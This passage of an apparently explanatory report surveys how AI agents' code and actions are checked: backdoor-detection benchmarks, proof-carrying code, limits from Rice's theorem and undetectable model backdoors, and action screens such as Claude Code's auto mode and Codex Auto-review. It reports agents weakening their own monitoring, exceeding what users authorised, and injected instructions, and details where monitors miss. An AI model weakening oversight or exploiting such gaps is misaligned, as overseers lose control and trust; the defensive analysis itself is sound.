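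On harmless changes, Lily raised false alarms in 17 of 8,640 runs, or 0.2 per cent. All 17 came from seven of the 432 changes, and most of those seven were very large. On harmless releases, the false-alarm rate was 4.3 per cent. Lily looks only for what a new version adds, so it would miss a backdoor already in the old version. Kokkonis and colleagues say Lily would probably have stopped the real attacks on vsFTPd and two other programs, but they didn't test it on xz.

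AI models find it harder to detect backdoors when they have only the compiled program. In *We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries and asked AI + Ghidra*, Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in web servers and other network programs, compiled them and removed the names that help a human reader. AI agents then had to find the function containing the backdoor, using tools that turn machine code back into readable code. The best model in their first report, Claude Opus 4.6, succeeded 49 per cent of the time. On clean programs, the models reported nonexistent problems 28 per cent of the time. The researchers considered the backdoors fairly easy for a skilled person to spot.

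In one reported failure, Claude Opus 4.6 found the exact function in which a program ran commands sent by a stranger. Because the program sometimes has a legitimate reason to run commands, the model treated the function as legitimate without checking where the commands came from. In another case, Gemini 3 Pro reported a nonexistent backdoor in a part of the program that only reads a number. Both models gave fluent explanations for their wrong conclusions, so a checker's explanation is much weaker evidence than a location and a test that anyone can repeat.

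Quesma's *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?* gives later results from the same benchmark, which depend heavily on the model and its settings. GPT-5.2 Codex found 9 per cent of the backdoors at its ordinary setting. At its highest reasoning-effort setting, it found 46 per cent and raised no false alarms. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 49 per cent, with a false-alarm rate of 17 per cent. These models all predate the second half of 2026, and newer ones may do far better. The best score rose from 21 per cent for a model released in March 2025 to 49 per cent for one released in February 2026.

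The perfect record on clean programs is weak evidence of a low false-alarm rate, because the whole benchmark has only 33 tasks. Even if all of them had been clean programs, 33 correct answers would only rule out false-alarm rates above roughly 9 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Grabowski and colleagues think a practical tool needs a rate below 0.001 per cent. Demonstrating that would require running the tool on about 300,000 clean programs without a false alarm.

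AI models can find backdoors more easily when they compare two versions of a program. In a case study in *Binary Diff Summarization using Large Language Models* (2025), GPT-5 and the smaller GPT-5 mini summarised the differences between a clean version of the xz library and the backdoored one. Both models ranked the malicious functions among the five most sensitive of the 79 that differed. Both also judged the update malicious when given GPT-5's summaries. When given GPT-5 mini's summaries, GPT-5 still judged it malicious, but GPT-5 mini judged it harmless. The attack was already famous when these models were released, so they may have recognised it.

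Models score much higher in tests on malicious packages. A package is a ready-made component that programmers download. According to the *MOLOT System Card* (2026), Zahan and colleagues reached 99 per cent precision on 5,115 packages from npm, the main library of JavaScript components, meaning that 99 per cent of the alarms were correct. But many malicious packages exist only to do harm, which makes them easier to recognise than one bad line in a useful program. *An Evaluation of Large Language Models for Detection of Malicious Python Packages* (2026) also points out that most evaluations score only the verdict on a whole package and rarely check whether the model identified the harmful behaviour. A model could reach the right verdict for a bad reason, and the verdict alone would be little help to a company that wanted to repair the code.

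None of these experiments tested a reviewer against a much more capable author trying to evade it, which is the situation people worry about most with advanced agents.

### Measurements on other flaws

The largest tests of AI code review concern ordinary security flaws. In August 2025, the American defence research agency DARPA held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge, in which seven teams' systems searched real open-source programs without human help. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the systems together found 54 of 63 planted flaws (86 per cent) and repaired 43. In the semifinal a year earlier, teams had found 37 per cent. The average cost was about $152 per task.

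Most of the planted flaws imitated past accidents, although a few were backdoors. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) analysed the final and found that it rewarded reliability as much as ingenuity. Ordinary fuzzing, without any AI, could find 34 of the 63 flaws under laboratory conditions. Differences in how reliably the systems kept running explain most of the gap in scores. Three teams had severe problems, and for two of them the likely trigger was a single program that needed about a terabyte of disk space. The AI components helped most when the system knew which lines had changed. Of the 22 flaws that the teams found and fuzzing alone could not, 15 were in tasks of this kind. This is encouraging for checkers, since a checker reviewing an agent's changes also knows which lines have changed.

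The competition also tested judgement separately from search, by asking the systems to classify 13 automated bug reports, of which eight were valid and five invalid. Two teams that relied mainly on a language model's judgement classified 9 and 10 of them correctly. Approving every report would have got 8 right. Teams that accepted a report mainly when they had a matching attack judged fewer reports. Two of these teams made no mistakes, though one of them judged only one report, and a third accepted two invalid reports. Thirteen reports are too few for a firm conclusion, but the results suggest that the models of 2025 were much better at finding and demonstrating flaws than at judging whether a reported flaw was real.

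Newer models find flaws on a much larger scale. Anthropic (2026) reported that by 2 November its Claude models had found 37,966 candidate flaws in open-source software. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of these and confirmed 94.2 per cent of those they reviewed. In an update on the project, Anthropic noted that Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, had found 2,000 bugs in its own systems with one of these models and considered the false-positive rate better than that of human testers.

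These figures don't include a miss rate, because nobody knows how many flaws the programs contain. The reviewed candidates weren't a random sample, because Anthropic prioritized the most serious ones. People had reviewed only about a sixth of the candidates, and maintainers had repaired 629 flaws. Anthropic says that human review limits the pace. The models' severity ratings aren't reliable for deciding what to review first, either. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* reports that, in a set of 27 findings, the model overstated the severity of 13 and understated that of one.

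OpenAI reported that Aardvark found 92 per cent of known and planted flaws in a set of test repositories, but did not give its false-positive rate. OpenAI says Aardvark's successor, Codex Security, has cut false positives by more than half, again without giving the rate.

| Test | What the tool searched | Share found | False alarms | Kind of tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lily, single changes | Source code of 13 programs, old and new versions | 90% | 0.2% of runs | Fixed procedure, ten minutes |
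| Lily, full releases | The same programs | 83% | 4.3% of runs | Fixed procedure, ten minutes |
| Quesma, GPT-5.2 Codex at highest effort | Compiled programs | 46% | 0% of a small set | AI agent, minutes |
| Quesma, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Compiled programs | 49% | 17% | AI agent, minutes |
| DARPA final, seven systems combined | Source code with 63 planted flaws | 86% | Varied widely by team | Autonomous systems, about 143 hours |
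| Aardvark | Test repositories | 92% | Not published | AI agent, runs continuously |
| Anthropic's models | Open-source software | Unknown | 5.8% of reviewed findings | AI agents |

Most of the impressive AI results therefore come from agents, which decide what to read, write attacks, run them and try again. In the DARPA final they did this for six days. Those results show that AI can find many flaws, but not that a system which only estimates probabilities could find as many. The best evidence for tools without goals comes from Lily and from the tests in which a model judged one file or one set of summaries. Lily's record shows that a fixed procedure can do a lot of the searching, at least when somebody has prepared the program for fuzzing.

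### One backdoor in 10,000 changes

A false-alarm rate of 1 per cent sounds good, but it can make a checker very hard to use when backdoors are rare. Suppose a company's agents submit 10,000 changes and one contains a backdoor. The checker detects 90 per cent of backdoors and flags 1 per cent of harmless changes. On average it will raise

9,999 × 0.01 ≈ 100 false alarms

and 0.9 correct ones. The chance that a flagged change really contains a backdoor is

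0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 100) ≈ 0.9 per cent

If a programmer needs half an hour to investigate each alarm, the company will spend about 50 hours looking for one backdoor, and there is a 10 per cent chance that the checker never flagged it. By the ninetieth false alarm, the programmer may also be less careful.

The next table keeps the detection rate at 90 per cent and changes only the false-alarm rate.

| False-alarm rate | Where the rate comes from | False alarms | Chance that an alarm is correct |
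|---|---|---|---|
| 28% | Average of AI models on clean compiled programs | 2,800 | 0.03% |
| 4.3% | Lily on full releases | 430 | 0.2% |
| 1% | The example above | 100 | 0.9% |
| 0.2% | Lily on single changes | 20 | 4% |
| 0.001% | The target of Grabowski and colleagues | 0.1 | 90% |

This is also why the high precision on npm packages would not carry over to a company's everyday work. *CASHEWS* used 4,884 files, half of them malicious, but in practice harmless packages greatly outnumber malicious ones. In an evenly split set, a tool with 99 per cent precision has a false-alarm rate of about 1 per cent. If only one item in 10,000 were malicious, the same tool's precision would fall below 1 per cent. Anthropic's 94.2 per cent, by contrast, is high partly because old open-source programs contain many accidental flaws.

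The checker's alarms are much more likely to be correct if there is reason to suspect the agent. If one in every hundred changes had a backdoor, then out of 10,000 changes the same checker would flag 90 of the 100 backdoors and 99 harmless changes, so nearly half its alarms would be correct. A company can't know in advance how common backdoors are. If an agent attempts sabotage only once, when the stakes are high, backdoors are as rare as they can be and the share of false alarms is at its highest.

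Alarms take people less time to check when they come with a working demonstration, because software can test them and discard many false ones before anyone reads them. But reviewers can't be required to provide a demonstration for every alarm, because a reviewer who found the xz backdoor would not have had the secret key needed to use it.

The number of alarms is already a practical problem. Codex Security examined more than 1.2 million changes in 30 days and reported 792 critical and 10,561 high-severity findings, according to The Hacker News (2026). That is about one serious finding for every 106 changes. Reviewing these findings at half an hour each would take one person nearly three years of full-time work.

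### Proof instead of search

A search can miss a backdoor, but a mathematical proof can rule out whole classes of them, even if the system that writes the proof is untrustworthy. George Necula proposed a version of this in 1997, called proof-carrying code. It requires a specification, a precise statement of what the program must and must not do. The untrusted author, here the overseen agent, submits the program with a proof that the program meets the specification. A small fixed program then checks every step of the proof and accepts or rejects it.

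This proof checker is about as far from an agent as software can be. It isn't trained, it has no goals, and an expert can read all of its code. It rejects any proof in which a step doesn't follow from the earlier ones, no matter how clever the agent is or why it wrote the program. The agent has to do the difficult work of finding the proof, while the company only needs to run the checker.

For decades, writing proofs took too much work for this method to be used on ordinary software. The best-known example of the method is seL4, the core of a small operating system, which Gerwin Klein and colleagues verified in 2009. The proof for its roughly 8,700 lines of C code was about 200,000 lines long, and the project took roughly 20 person-years.

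AI is reducing that cost quickly. In *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues gave language models formal specifications and asked for programs with proofs. The models succeeded on 82 per cent of the problems in Dafny, a programming language designed for verification, 44 per cent in Verus, a verification tool for the language Rust, and 27 per cent in Lean, a language that mathematicians use for proofs. The Dafny result is higher partly because Dafny fills in many proof steps automatically. On an older set of Dafny problems, where models only had to complete the proof, the best result had risen from 68 to 96 per cent in about a year. These were mostly small, self-contained problems, and the models are now more than a year old. A failed attempt uses computing time but is otherwise fairly harmless, because the proof checker rejects it and the agent can try again.

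The specification is a much more serious problem. Suppose the company requires that every customer who enters the correct password can sign in. The login program with the hidden password meets this requirement, but it also admits the attacker, which the specification doesn't forbid. Adding a rule that nobody may sign in to an account without that account's password would exclude this backdoor. The specification would still permit a program that sends every password to a stranger, because both rules cover only who can sign in.

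Someone has to think of each of these requirements. If the agent writes the specification as well as the code, the company has to check the specification for omissions. This is a smaller task than reviewing untrusted code, because a specification can describe what a program does without describing how, and one specification can serve for many later versions. But a missing rule is harder to find than a bad line of code, because reviewers can't see it in the text and have to think of it themselves.

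Tests specify only part of what a program should do, and the DARPA final shows how much they can miss. Zhang and colleagues had two existing AI tools repair the planted flaws and kept only the repairs that passed all the automatic tests. When experts read these repairs, they rejected 38 per cent of one tool's and 46 per cent of the other's, although as far as anyone knows neither tool was trying to deceive. Some of the rejected repairs stopped the crash without removing its cause, and others changed what the program did in ways that no test covered.

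Verified programs can also fail because of mistakes outside what the proofs cover. In 2017, Pedro Fonseca and colleagues examined three verified systems for coordinating groups of computers and found 16 bugs. The bugs were in the specifications, the verification tools and the unverified code that connected the systems to the rest of the machine, and none were in the core methods that the proofs covered. A company could reasonably demand proofs for the few components that guard passwords and permissions, but nobody would want to write specifications for much of what an ordinary website does.

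### Limits on detection

A theorem that Henry Rice published in 1953 rules out a perfect backdoor detector. Under the theorem, no algorithm can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether the program has a given behavioral property, unless all programs have that property or none do.

No program can detect backdoors perfectly. For any program P, one can write a new program that runs P and then opens a backdoor. The new program has a working backdoor only if P finishes, so a perfect detector would reveal whether P ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine this for every P.

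Rice's theorem applies to ordinary code, but it only rules out a checker that gives the right answer for every possible program. A real checker can answer "not sure", and the company can treat that as a refusal. The checker will then reject some harmless programs, but it need never approve a bad one. Companies can also insist on code that is easy to analyse, as many already do for aircraft and medical devices. Proof-carrying code takes a similar approach, in which the checker rejects any program whose author can't supply a proof. The theorem therefore guarantees some misses, false alarms or refusals, but it doesn't determine how many a company will meet in practice.

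A stronger result concerns trained AI models. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) considers a company that pays an outsider to train a model, for example one that decides who receives a loan. The outsider keeps a secret key that lets them reverse the decision on any application by changing it slightly. The paper proves two main results, both under standard cryptographic assumptions.

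In the first case, the company can test the model on as many applications as it likes but can't look inside it. It won't find, in any reasonable time, even one application on which the backdoored model differs from an honestly trained one. In the second case, which covers certain simple training methods, the company can examine every number in the model and all the training data and still can't tell the two models apart.

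The result about testing also holds for ordinary programs, which can contain the same kind of lock, so it is a strong reason not to rely on tests alone. But someone who reads the source code can see the lock and ask why a loan program needs one. The result about full inspection doesn't carry over so easily. It relies on honest training also starting from random numbers, so that the outsider's numbers look no different from the ones used in honest training. In readable source code, each line is supposed to have a purpose, and a reviewer can reject a block of unexplained numbers.

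But an agent's work may include trained models as well as code. If the login program recognises faces, the backdoor might be in the model that the forty changed lines load, not in the lines themselves. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes malicious logic in a model's parameters as harder to detect than malicious source code. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024), Goldwasser and other colleagues showed that one can remove the effect of a backdoor from some simple kinds of model without finding out whether there was one.

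## Screening an agent's proposed actions

A checker that screens commands may have only seconds to decide, because a command can cause harm as soon as it runs. Suppose an agent asks to delete an "old backups" folder from a nearly full server. A guardrail holds the command while the checker estimates the chance of harm, then runs it, refuses it or asks a person to decide. If the guardrail refuses, it usually gives a reason so the agent can try something safer, such as moving the folder to another disk.

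This protects the company only if the agent has no other way to run commands. OpenAI has disclosed cases in which its agents weakened their own monitoring, so the agent also needs to be unable to change the guardrail's settings.

### Comparing an action with doing nothing

The guardrail that Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2026 relies on a predictor whose training gives it no stake in the outcome. For each proposed action, the predictor estimates the probability of a harmful event, H, twice: once assuming that the system goes ahead, and once assuming that it does nothing. The guardrail then compares the log-odds, ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), and withholds the action if

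(log-odds of H if the system acts) − (log-odds of H if it abstains) ≥ threshold

Suppose the predictor gives a 2 per cent chance of serious harm if the agent deletes the folder and a 0.1 per cent chance if it does nothing. The difference is

ln(0.02 ÷ 0.98) − ln(0.001 ÷ 0.999) ≈ −3.9 + 6.9 ≈ 3.0

A threshold of 2 allows actions that multiply the odds of harm by up to about 7.4. The deletion multiplies them by about 20, so the threshold blocks it.

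The result changes if doing nothing is also risky. Suppose the disk will be full by tonight, H includes the website failing, and the chance of harm from doing nothing is 1 per cent. The difference is now only 0.7, so the guardrail allows the deletion even though its risk is still 2 per cent.

Because the rule measures relative risk, it can allow a dangerous action when doing nothing is also risky. If doing nothing carries a 30 per cent chance of harm and acting carries a 70 per cent chance, the difference in log-odds is 1.7, and a threshold of 2 lets the action through. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the rule assumes withholding the action is safe. They write that where it isn't, the threshold needs a separate analysis and the agent needs a cautious default action.

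At the other extreme, raising the risk from one in a million to twenty in a million also gives a log-odds difference of 3.0, although the added risk is tiny. The 2026 design avoids infinite log-odds by replacing any probability below a chosen floor with the floor. With a floor of one in 10,000, the guardrail would treat these two risks as equal. That is sensible when the harm is losing a folder of old backups, but much less so when the harm could kill a million people.

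### When plausible explanations disagree

The predictor's estimate is an average over different explanations of the evidence, so it can hide a serious danger. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) compares the problem to consulting a committee of wise people. Each member has a theory that fits the data, and one of the theories is right, but nobody knows which. If the member with the correct theory is in the minority, a vote can approve a harmful action.

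The figures in this table are invented.

| Explanation | Plausibility given the evidence | Chance that the deletion does harm |
|---|---|---|
| Every file has a good copy elsewhere | 90% | 1% |
| The copies are months out of date | 9% | 40% |
| There are no copies | 1% | 95% |

The average chance of harm is about 5 per cent. A guardrail that always used the most alarming explanation would estimate 95 per cent, but it would also reject nearly every action, because almost any action looks disastrous under some far-fetched explanation. Bengio and colleagues look for an explanation that is cautious but still plausible.

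Their simpler method multiplies each explanation's plausibility by its chance of harm and picks the explanation with the largest product. Here that is the one with outdated copies, so the guardrail uses its figure of 40 per cent. They prove that, after enough observations, the figure chosen this way is at least as high as the true chance of harm. The proof doesn't establish how many observations are enough. It also assumes that the observations are independent samples from a source that never changes, which is unrealistic for an agent whose own actions change the server.

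A more general method drops that assumption. It ranks the explanations by plausibility and keeps each one that holds at least a fraction α of the combined plausibility of itself and everything ranked above it. The guardrail then uses the highest chance of harm among those it has kept. With α = 0.05, it keeps the first two explanations and uses 40 per cent. With α = 0.005, it also keeps the third and uses 95 per cent. The probability that this figure never falls below the true chance of harm, at any step, is at least

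1 − α ÷ (prior probability of the true explanation)

If the true explanation had a prior probability of 10 per cent, α = 0.005 would give a 95 per cent guarantee, while α = 0.05 would give only 50 per cent. A stronger guarantee therefore requires a smaller α, which makes the guardrail more cautious. In a realistic case, the true explanation would be one of an enormous number and would have a tiny prior. A useful guarantee would then need an even smaller α, and the guardrail would probably keep so many explanations that at least one would nearly always predict harm.

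The theorem also requires the true explanation to be among the candidates and the plausibility of each candidate to be known. Bengio and colleagues suggest that neural networks could approximate these plausibilities, but they list the effect of the networks' errors as an open problem. Another open problem is finding the cautious explanation quickly enough to screen actions as they arrive.

The researchers tested the idea on a simulated gambling machine with ten options. Rewards depended on a hidden pattern that the agent had to learn by playing. If a reward exceeded a limit, the machine exploded and the game ended, so the options with the highest rewards were also the most dangerous. The researchers intended this to imitate a user whose profits conflict with safety. Each game lasted at most 25 turns, and they ran 10,000 games with each guardrail.

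With a very small α, the guardrail refused almost everything, which led to few explosions and little reward. With α close to 1, it rarely refused and the machine often exploded. At values in between, it performed slightly better or slightly worse than a guardrail that used the plain average. The machine had 1,024 equally likely patterns, so the guarantee was empty unless α was below about 0.001, towards the end of the range where the guardrail refused most actions. The experiment therefore gives little reason to prefer the cautious bound to an average in practice.

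Bengio and colleagues also consider cases where the record of past harm can be wrong. One explanation might define harm correctly, while another defines it as whatever the record shows. Both explanations fit the data equally well as long as the record is accurate. A guardrail with a small enough α keeps both explanations, so it could block a first attempt to tamper with the record if the correct explanation counts tampering as harm.

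### Learned judges in coding tools

The screens that companies already use in coding tools are much simpler. A language model decides whether to allow an action, without a mathematical guarantee about its answer.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked its user to approve each command. Users accepted 93 per cent of these requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and many stopped reading them carefully. Auto mode hands most approvals to a classifier, a language model that judges whether an action is dangerous and whether the user has authorised it. Fixed rules first let through actions that are harmless or easy to undo, such as reading a file or editing one inside the project. Most other actions, including commands like the server deletion, go to the classifier.

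To save time and money, the classifier works in two stages. A quick filter gives a one-word answer and leans towards blocking. The model then reasons step by step about only the flagged actions before deciding whether to block them. On 10,000 real actions from Anthropic's staff, the filter flagged 8.5 per cent, and the slower stage reduced this to 0.4 per cent.

The slower stage also cleared some dangerous actions. Anthropic collected 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than its user wanted. The filter alone missed 6.6 per cent of them, but the full system missed 17 per cent. With so few cases, the full system's true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9 to 30 per cent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to tidy up a proposed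 change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, can act without review inside a sandbox, and a separate Codex agent judges any action that would reach outside it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) illustrates the system with 10,000 actions, of which 9,280 stay inside the sandbox. The reviewing agent rejects seven of the other 720. After four of the rejections, the main agent finds a safer way to continue. After the other three, it stops and asks the user, who would otherwise have had to review all 720 actions.

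Auto-review approved 99.1 per cent of a sample of real requests that users had approved. The other 0.9 per cent were false alarms only if the users were right to approve them, and approval from people who approve almost everything is weak evidence of that. Auto-review missed 9.7 per cent of invented cases of excessive initiative, such as deleting data without permission.

Human reviewers are a weak baseline for these judges. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which 1,053 paid testers each met one clearly dangerous command among their ordinary approval requests. The testers rejected it 13.6 per cent of the time, while auto mode blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. The testers' rejection rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. They may have been less careful than usual because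 they were working in a test environment rather than on their own projects. Testers stopped only six of the commands that auto mode allowed, so requiring both to approve would have raised the share blocked only to 89.6 per cent.

The results were much worse when the user's instructions were unclear. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode with 128 requests that made their purpose clear but left the target, scale or risk of the action vague. BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports that 142 of the 253 resulting actions went beyond what the user had authorised, and that auto mode missed 115 of those 142. The figures imply that 51 of the missed actions, nearly half, never reached the classifier, because the fixed rules save time by letting routine edits through unchecked.

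| Test | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode, real actions of Anthropic's staff | 17% of 52 | 0.4% of 10,000 |
| Auto mode, 1,000 invented attempts to send data outside | 5.7% | Not measured |
| Auto mode, vague requests | 81.0% | 19.8% |
| Auto mode, vague requests, only actions that the classifier judged | 70.3% | 31.9% |
| Auto mode, dangerous commands shown to 1,053 testers | 11% | Not measured |
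| Auto-review, invented cases of excessive initiative | 9.7% | 0.9% of requests that users had approved |

These rates show that a judge's miss rate depends heavily on how clearly the user has said what is allowed. The tests differ too much for the rates to rank the two products. Harmful actions are rare in ordinary use, just as backdoors are, so even a good judge's alarms may be mostly false. A false alarm is less disruptive here than in code review, because the agent can usually try another approach without involving anyone.

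The safety organisation Apollo Research has since attacked the classifier with invented cases, and Anthropic used some of the successful attacks to improve it. Across all the attacks, including a set that Anthropic never received, the miss rate fell from 12 to 7 per cent. The attacks were designed to find weaknesses, so these figures aren't estimates of the miss rate in everyday use.

Another test shows that a low rate of successful attacks may be weak evidence that the screen works. Trajectory Labs, a company that Anthropic hired, hid malicious instructions in material that the agents read. None of its 720 attempts succeeded against the latest Claude models with auto mode, but the average success rate without auto mode was only 0.09 per cent, so the models themselves provided nearly all the protection. The screen mattered more for Codex, where Auto-review reduced the success rate from 19.03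 to 5.83 per cent. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review after the test.

### What the judge gets to read

A judge needs context, but the agent or an outsider may have written some of that context to mislead it. Anthropic gives its classifier only the user's messages and the agent's commands. It removes the agent's explanations so the agent can't persuade the classifier to make a bad decision. It also removes the contents of files and web pages, where an attacker could have planted instructions. When Anthropic included all this material, the classifier did worse at catching excessive initiative. When it instead removed the user's messages too, leaving only the commands, the classifier missed fewer dangerous actions but blocked actions the user had plainly asked for.

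Chrome's browsing agent faces the same problem because it reads pages that anyone can write. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes instructions hidden in such pages as the main new threat to browsing agents. Google therefore added a separate model that checks the agent's actions and isn't exposed to untrusted content. SecurityWeek's *Google Fortifies Chrome Agentic AI Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* reports that Chrome also uses website isolation and user confirmations, so its security doesn't depend on that model alone.

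This isolation deprives the classifier of information it needs to judge some actions. A classifier that receives only the request "free up some space" and a deletion command has no information about whether the folder holds the only copy of last year's records. Anthropic gives the example of a user who asks an agent to cancel a job without naming it. If the agent then cancels job "abc123", the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked up that name or invented it.

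Anthropic has dealt with part of this problem by giving the classifier selected facts. The classifier now receives the project's current status before a command that could discard unsaved changes, and information on whether the destination is public or private before code leaves the machine. A company could screen the deletion in the same way if it had a reliable list of files that have copies elsewhere. However, the people who write the screen have to choose which facts to supply, and it is difficult to know in advance which ones will matter.

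### Screens that can recover

Refusing an action is safe only if doing nothing is safe. A self-driving car that refuses to steer while heading for an obstacle will hit it. *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) adapts a method from control theory, the mathematics of controlling machines, to screen actions while recovery is still possible.

The method starts with a margin that measures the distance from failure, such as the number of metres to the nearest obstacle. The value of a situation is the best result that the system could still achieve:

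V = the largest possible value, over all ways of continuing, of the smallest margin reached

If a car is 20 metres from a wall and needs 30 metres to turn away, its present margin is positive, but V is negative because every way of continuing ends in a crash. The screen estimates V for each action the agent proposes. If the estimate is positive, the screen allows the action. Otherwise, it replaces the action with one from a fallback policy trained by reinforcement learning to keep the margin as large as possible.

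Pandya and colleagues built such a screen, called ReGuard, from a small, 1-billion-parameter language model. In one test, it steered a simulated car past obstacles using only a written description of the scene. It reached the goal safely in 77.3 per cent of runs, compared with 39.5 per cent for GPT-5 without special training and with minimal reasoning. A version that received the car's exact position succeeded in 85.2 per cent. ReGuard still overestimated its ability to recover, identifying only 56 per cent of the actions from which its own recovery attempt then failed.

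The researchers also used ReGuard to screen three other language models as they drove. For comparison, they trained a monitor that predicted only whether the next action would cause a crash. Stopping the simulation when this monitor raised an alarm led to the fewest crashes, but the cars reached their goal no more often than without the monitor, and a real car can't stop instantly. Adding a recovery policy didn't help much, because the monitor usually raised the alarm too late.

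ReGuard gets its foresight by training on later outcomes, so it gives up some of the restrictions that make a non-agentic checker attractive. Its fallback policy chooses actions to bring about a result. In another experiment, ReGuard advised a simulated human driver. When the driver listened only to urgent advice, ReGuard wrote more alarming warnings and put the recommended action in capital letters. The driver's success rate rose from 26.4 to 41.6 per cent, with ReGuard intervening at 72.4 per cent of steps. Such warnings are useful on a road, but Bengio and colleagues want to avoid training their predictor to influence people to get a result.

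ReGuard also needs a simulator that reliably shows which actions end in failure. Building one is feasible for a car on a small track but much harder for the server, because nobody can simulate every future use of the company's records. Pandya and colleagues also tested a shopping agent that had to get a cart's total under $50 before checkout. ReGuard succeeded with seven of eight starting carts, but so did GPT-4o without special training. Eight carts are too few to show much about ordinary office work.

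Coding tools use a simpler kind of recovery: the screen gives a reason for its refusal and leaves the agent to find another way. In OpenAI's internal use, Codex found an acceptable alternative after more than half of the rejections, according to Trębacz and colleagues. Claude Code returns to the user after three refusals in a row or twenty in a session, or shuts down if it is running without a user. These limits prevent an agent from trying forever, but a sudden stop could leave a database half converted or a server without working software. Before an agent begins such a job, the company needs to prepare a safe way to stop it.

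### Fixed rules

Some decisions don't need a learned judge. An airline can compare two account numbers to prevent its customer-service agent from cancelling another passenger's ticket. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) calls such checks symbolic guardrails. They are ordinary program code, so they have no goals and treat the same facts the same way each time.

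Hong and colleagues reviewed 80 benchmarks, or standard tests, for the safety and security of AI agents. In 61 per cent of them, the agent received no safety requirements. In another 24 per cent, it received only general goals, such as refusing anything "unsafe", which are too vague to turn into reliable rules. The researchers then examined 126 more precise requirements for an airline agent, a voice assistant in a car and an assistant for medical records. They judged that code could enforce 93 of these, or 74 per cent, and that 88 of the 93 needed only simple checks. A typical check compares a command's inputs with a database or requires the user to confirm an action.

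In the experiments, every agent had the full list of requirements in its instructions. Without the rules in code, agents still broke at least one enforceable requirement in 20 to 78 per cent of tasks, depending on the model and the test. The airline agent's rate fell from 52 per cent with GPT-4o to 20 per cent with GPT-5. With the rules in code, the rate was zero in every test.

The study counted only violations that its rules could detect, and the same rules blocked them, so the count had to be zero however the agents behaved. The effect on the agents' work is more informative, because a strict screen could easily have made them less useful.

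| Test | Tasks completed without the rules | Tasks completed with the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Airline, GPT-4o | 36% | 48% |
| Airline, GPT-5 | 68% | 70% |
| Car assistant, GPT-5 | 59% | 72% |
| Medical records, GPT-5 | 59% | 67% |

The improvements for the car and medical assistants were statistically significant, but those for the airline agent could be due to chance. The researchers suggest that a refusal with a clear reason helped the agents correct mistakes that would otherwise have spoiled the task.

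Rules work best when an agent has a narrow job and a few known tools. None of the 55 benchmarks for general-purpose agents had precise requirements that applied to all their tasks. The medical requirements were harder to enforce than the others, and ten of them needed a doctor's knowledge, such as which units to use for a drug's dose. A language model wrote the medical requirements, so they may not match what a hospital would ask for.

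Other requirements depend on judgement. The airline agent wasn't supposed to offer compensation unless the passenger explicitly asked for it, and passengers can ask in many ways. Code could block compensation until the passenger typed the word "compensation", but this would frustrate many people with a fair claim. Hong and colleagues recommend using rules wherever possible and learned judges for the rest.

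On the server, a rule could block the deletion of any file without a second copy on another machine. It would take almost no time and would prevent the worst mistake. But it wouldn't detect that the second copy was damaged, and it would keep useless files forever if nobody had copied them. A learned judge could handle those exceptions, though it would make some errors.

### Small risks that add up

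A screen that checks actions one at a time can approve a series of actions that together cause a disaster. Suppose that on Monday the agent pauses the nightly copying of files to another machine because the network is slow. On Friday it deletes "old backups" because the other machine is supposed to have copies. Each action looks reasonable, but the combination destroys every file that has changed since Monday. The agent needn't have planned this, and a checker that considered only Friday's command might well approve it.

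The gambling-machine experiment showed how quickly risk accumulates even when the estimates are perfect. One of its guardrails knew the true chance of an explosion for every option. When it allowed any action with a risk of up to 10 per cent, explosions were frequent. An agent that takes a 10 per cent risk 25 times in a row has a

1 − 0.9²⁵ ≈ 93 per cent

chance of at least one explosion.

One remedy is to give the checker a longer memory. Claude Code's classifier receives the user's earlier messages and the agent's earlier commands, so it could connect Monday's commands with Friday's if both were in the same session. Rules can also track the order of events, for example by forbidding deletions while copying is paused. Only five of the 93 enforceable requirements that Hong and colleagues studied needed rules about the order of events or the flow of information, but their tasks were mostly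 short conversations. Agents that work for weeks would probably need more such rules.

Bengio and colleagues suggest another remedy, a risk budget for the whole period of use. If a company accepts a total increase of 2 in the log-odds of harm and expects 1,000 actions, it could allow each action an increase of 0.002, but almost any useful action might exceed that limit. The company could instead keep a running total and let a risky but important action use more of the budget than a routine one. Either method requires a proof or a good reason to believe that the individual increases add up to the total, and the 2026 paper leaves this to whoever builds the system.

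It also leaves open when the budget should reset. If the budget resets every morning, an agent that works all year gets 365 budgets. If it never resets, the screen will eventually refuse every action that carries any risk, including the deletion that would keep the website running.

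## When the checker is weaker than the agent or shares its faults

A checker that has no goals of its own and reads every line of a change can still fail to recognise a danger. This can happen when the agent is much more capable than the checker, or when the two have learned the same mistakes. In the second case, adding another checker of the same kind may not help much.

### Strategies that people could not recognise

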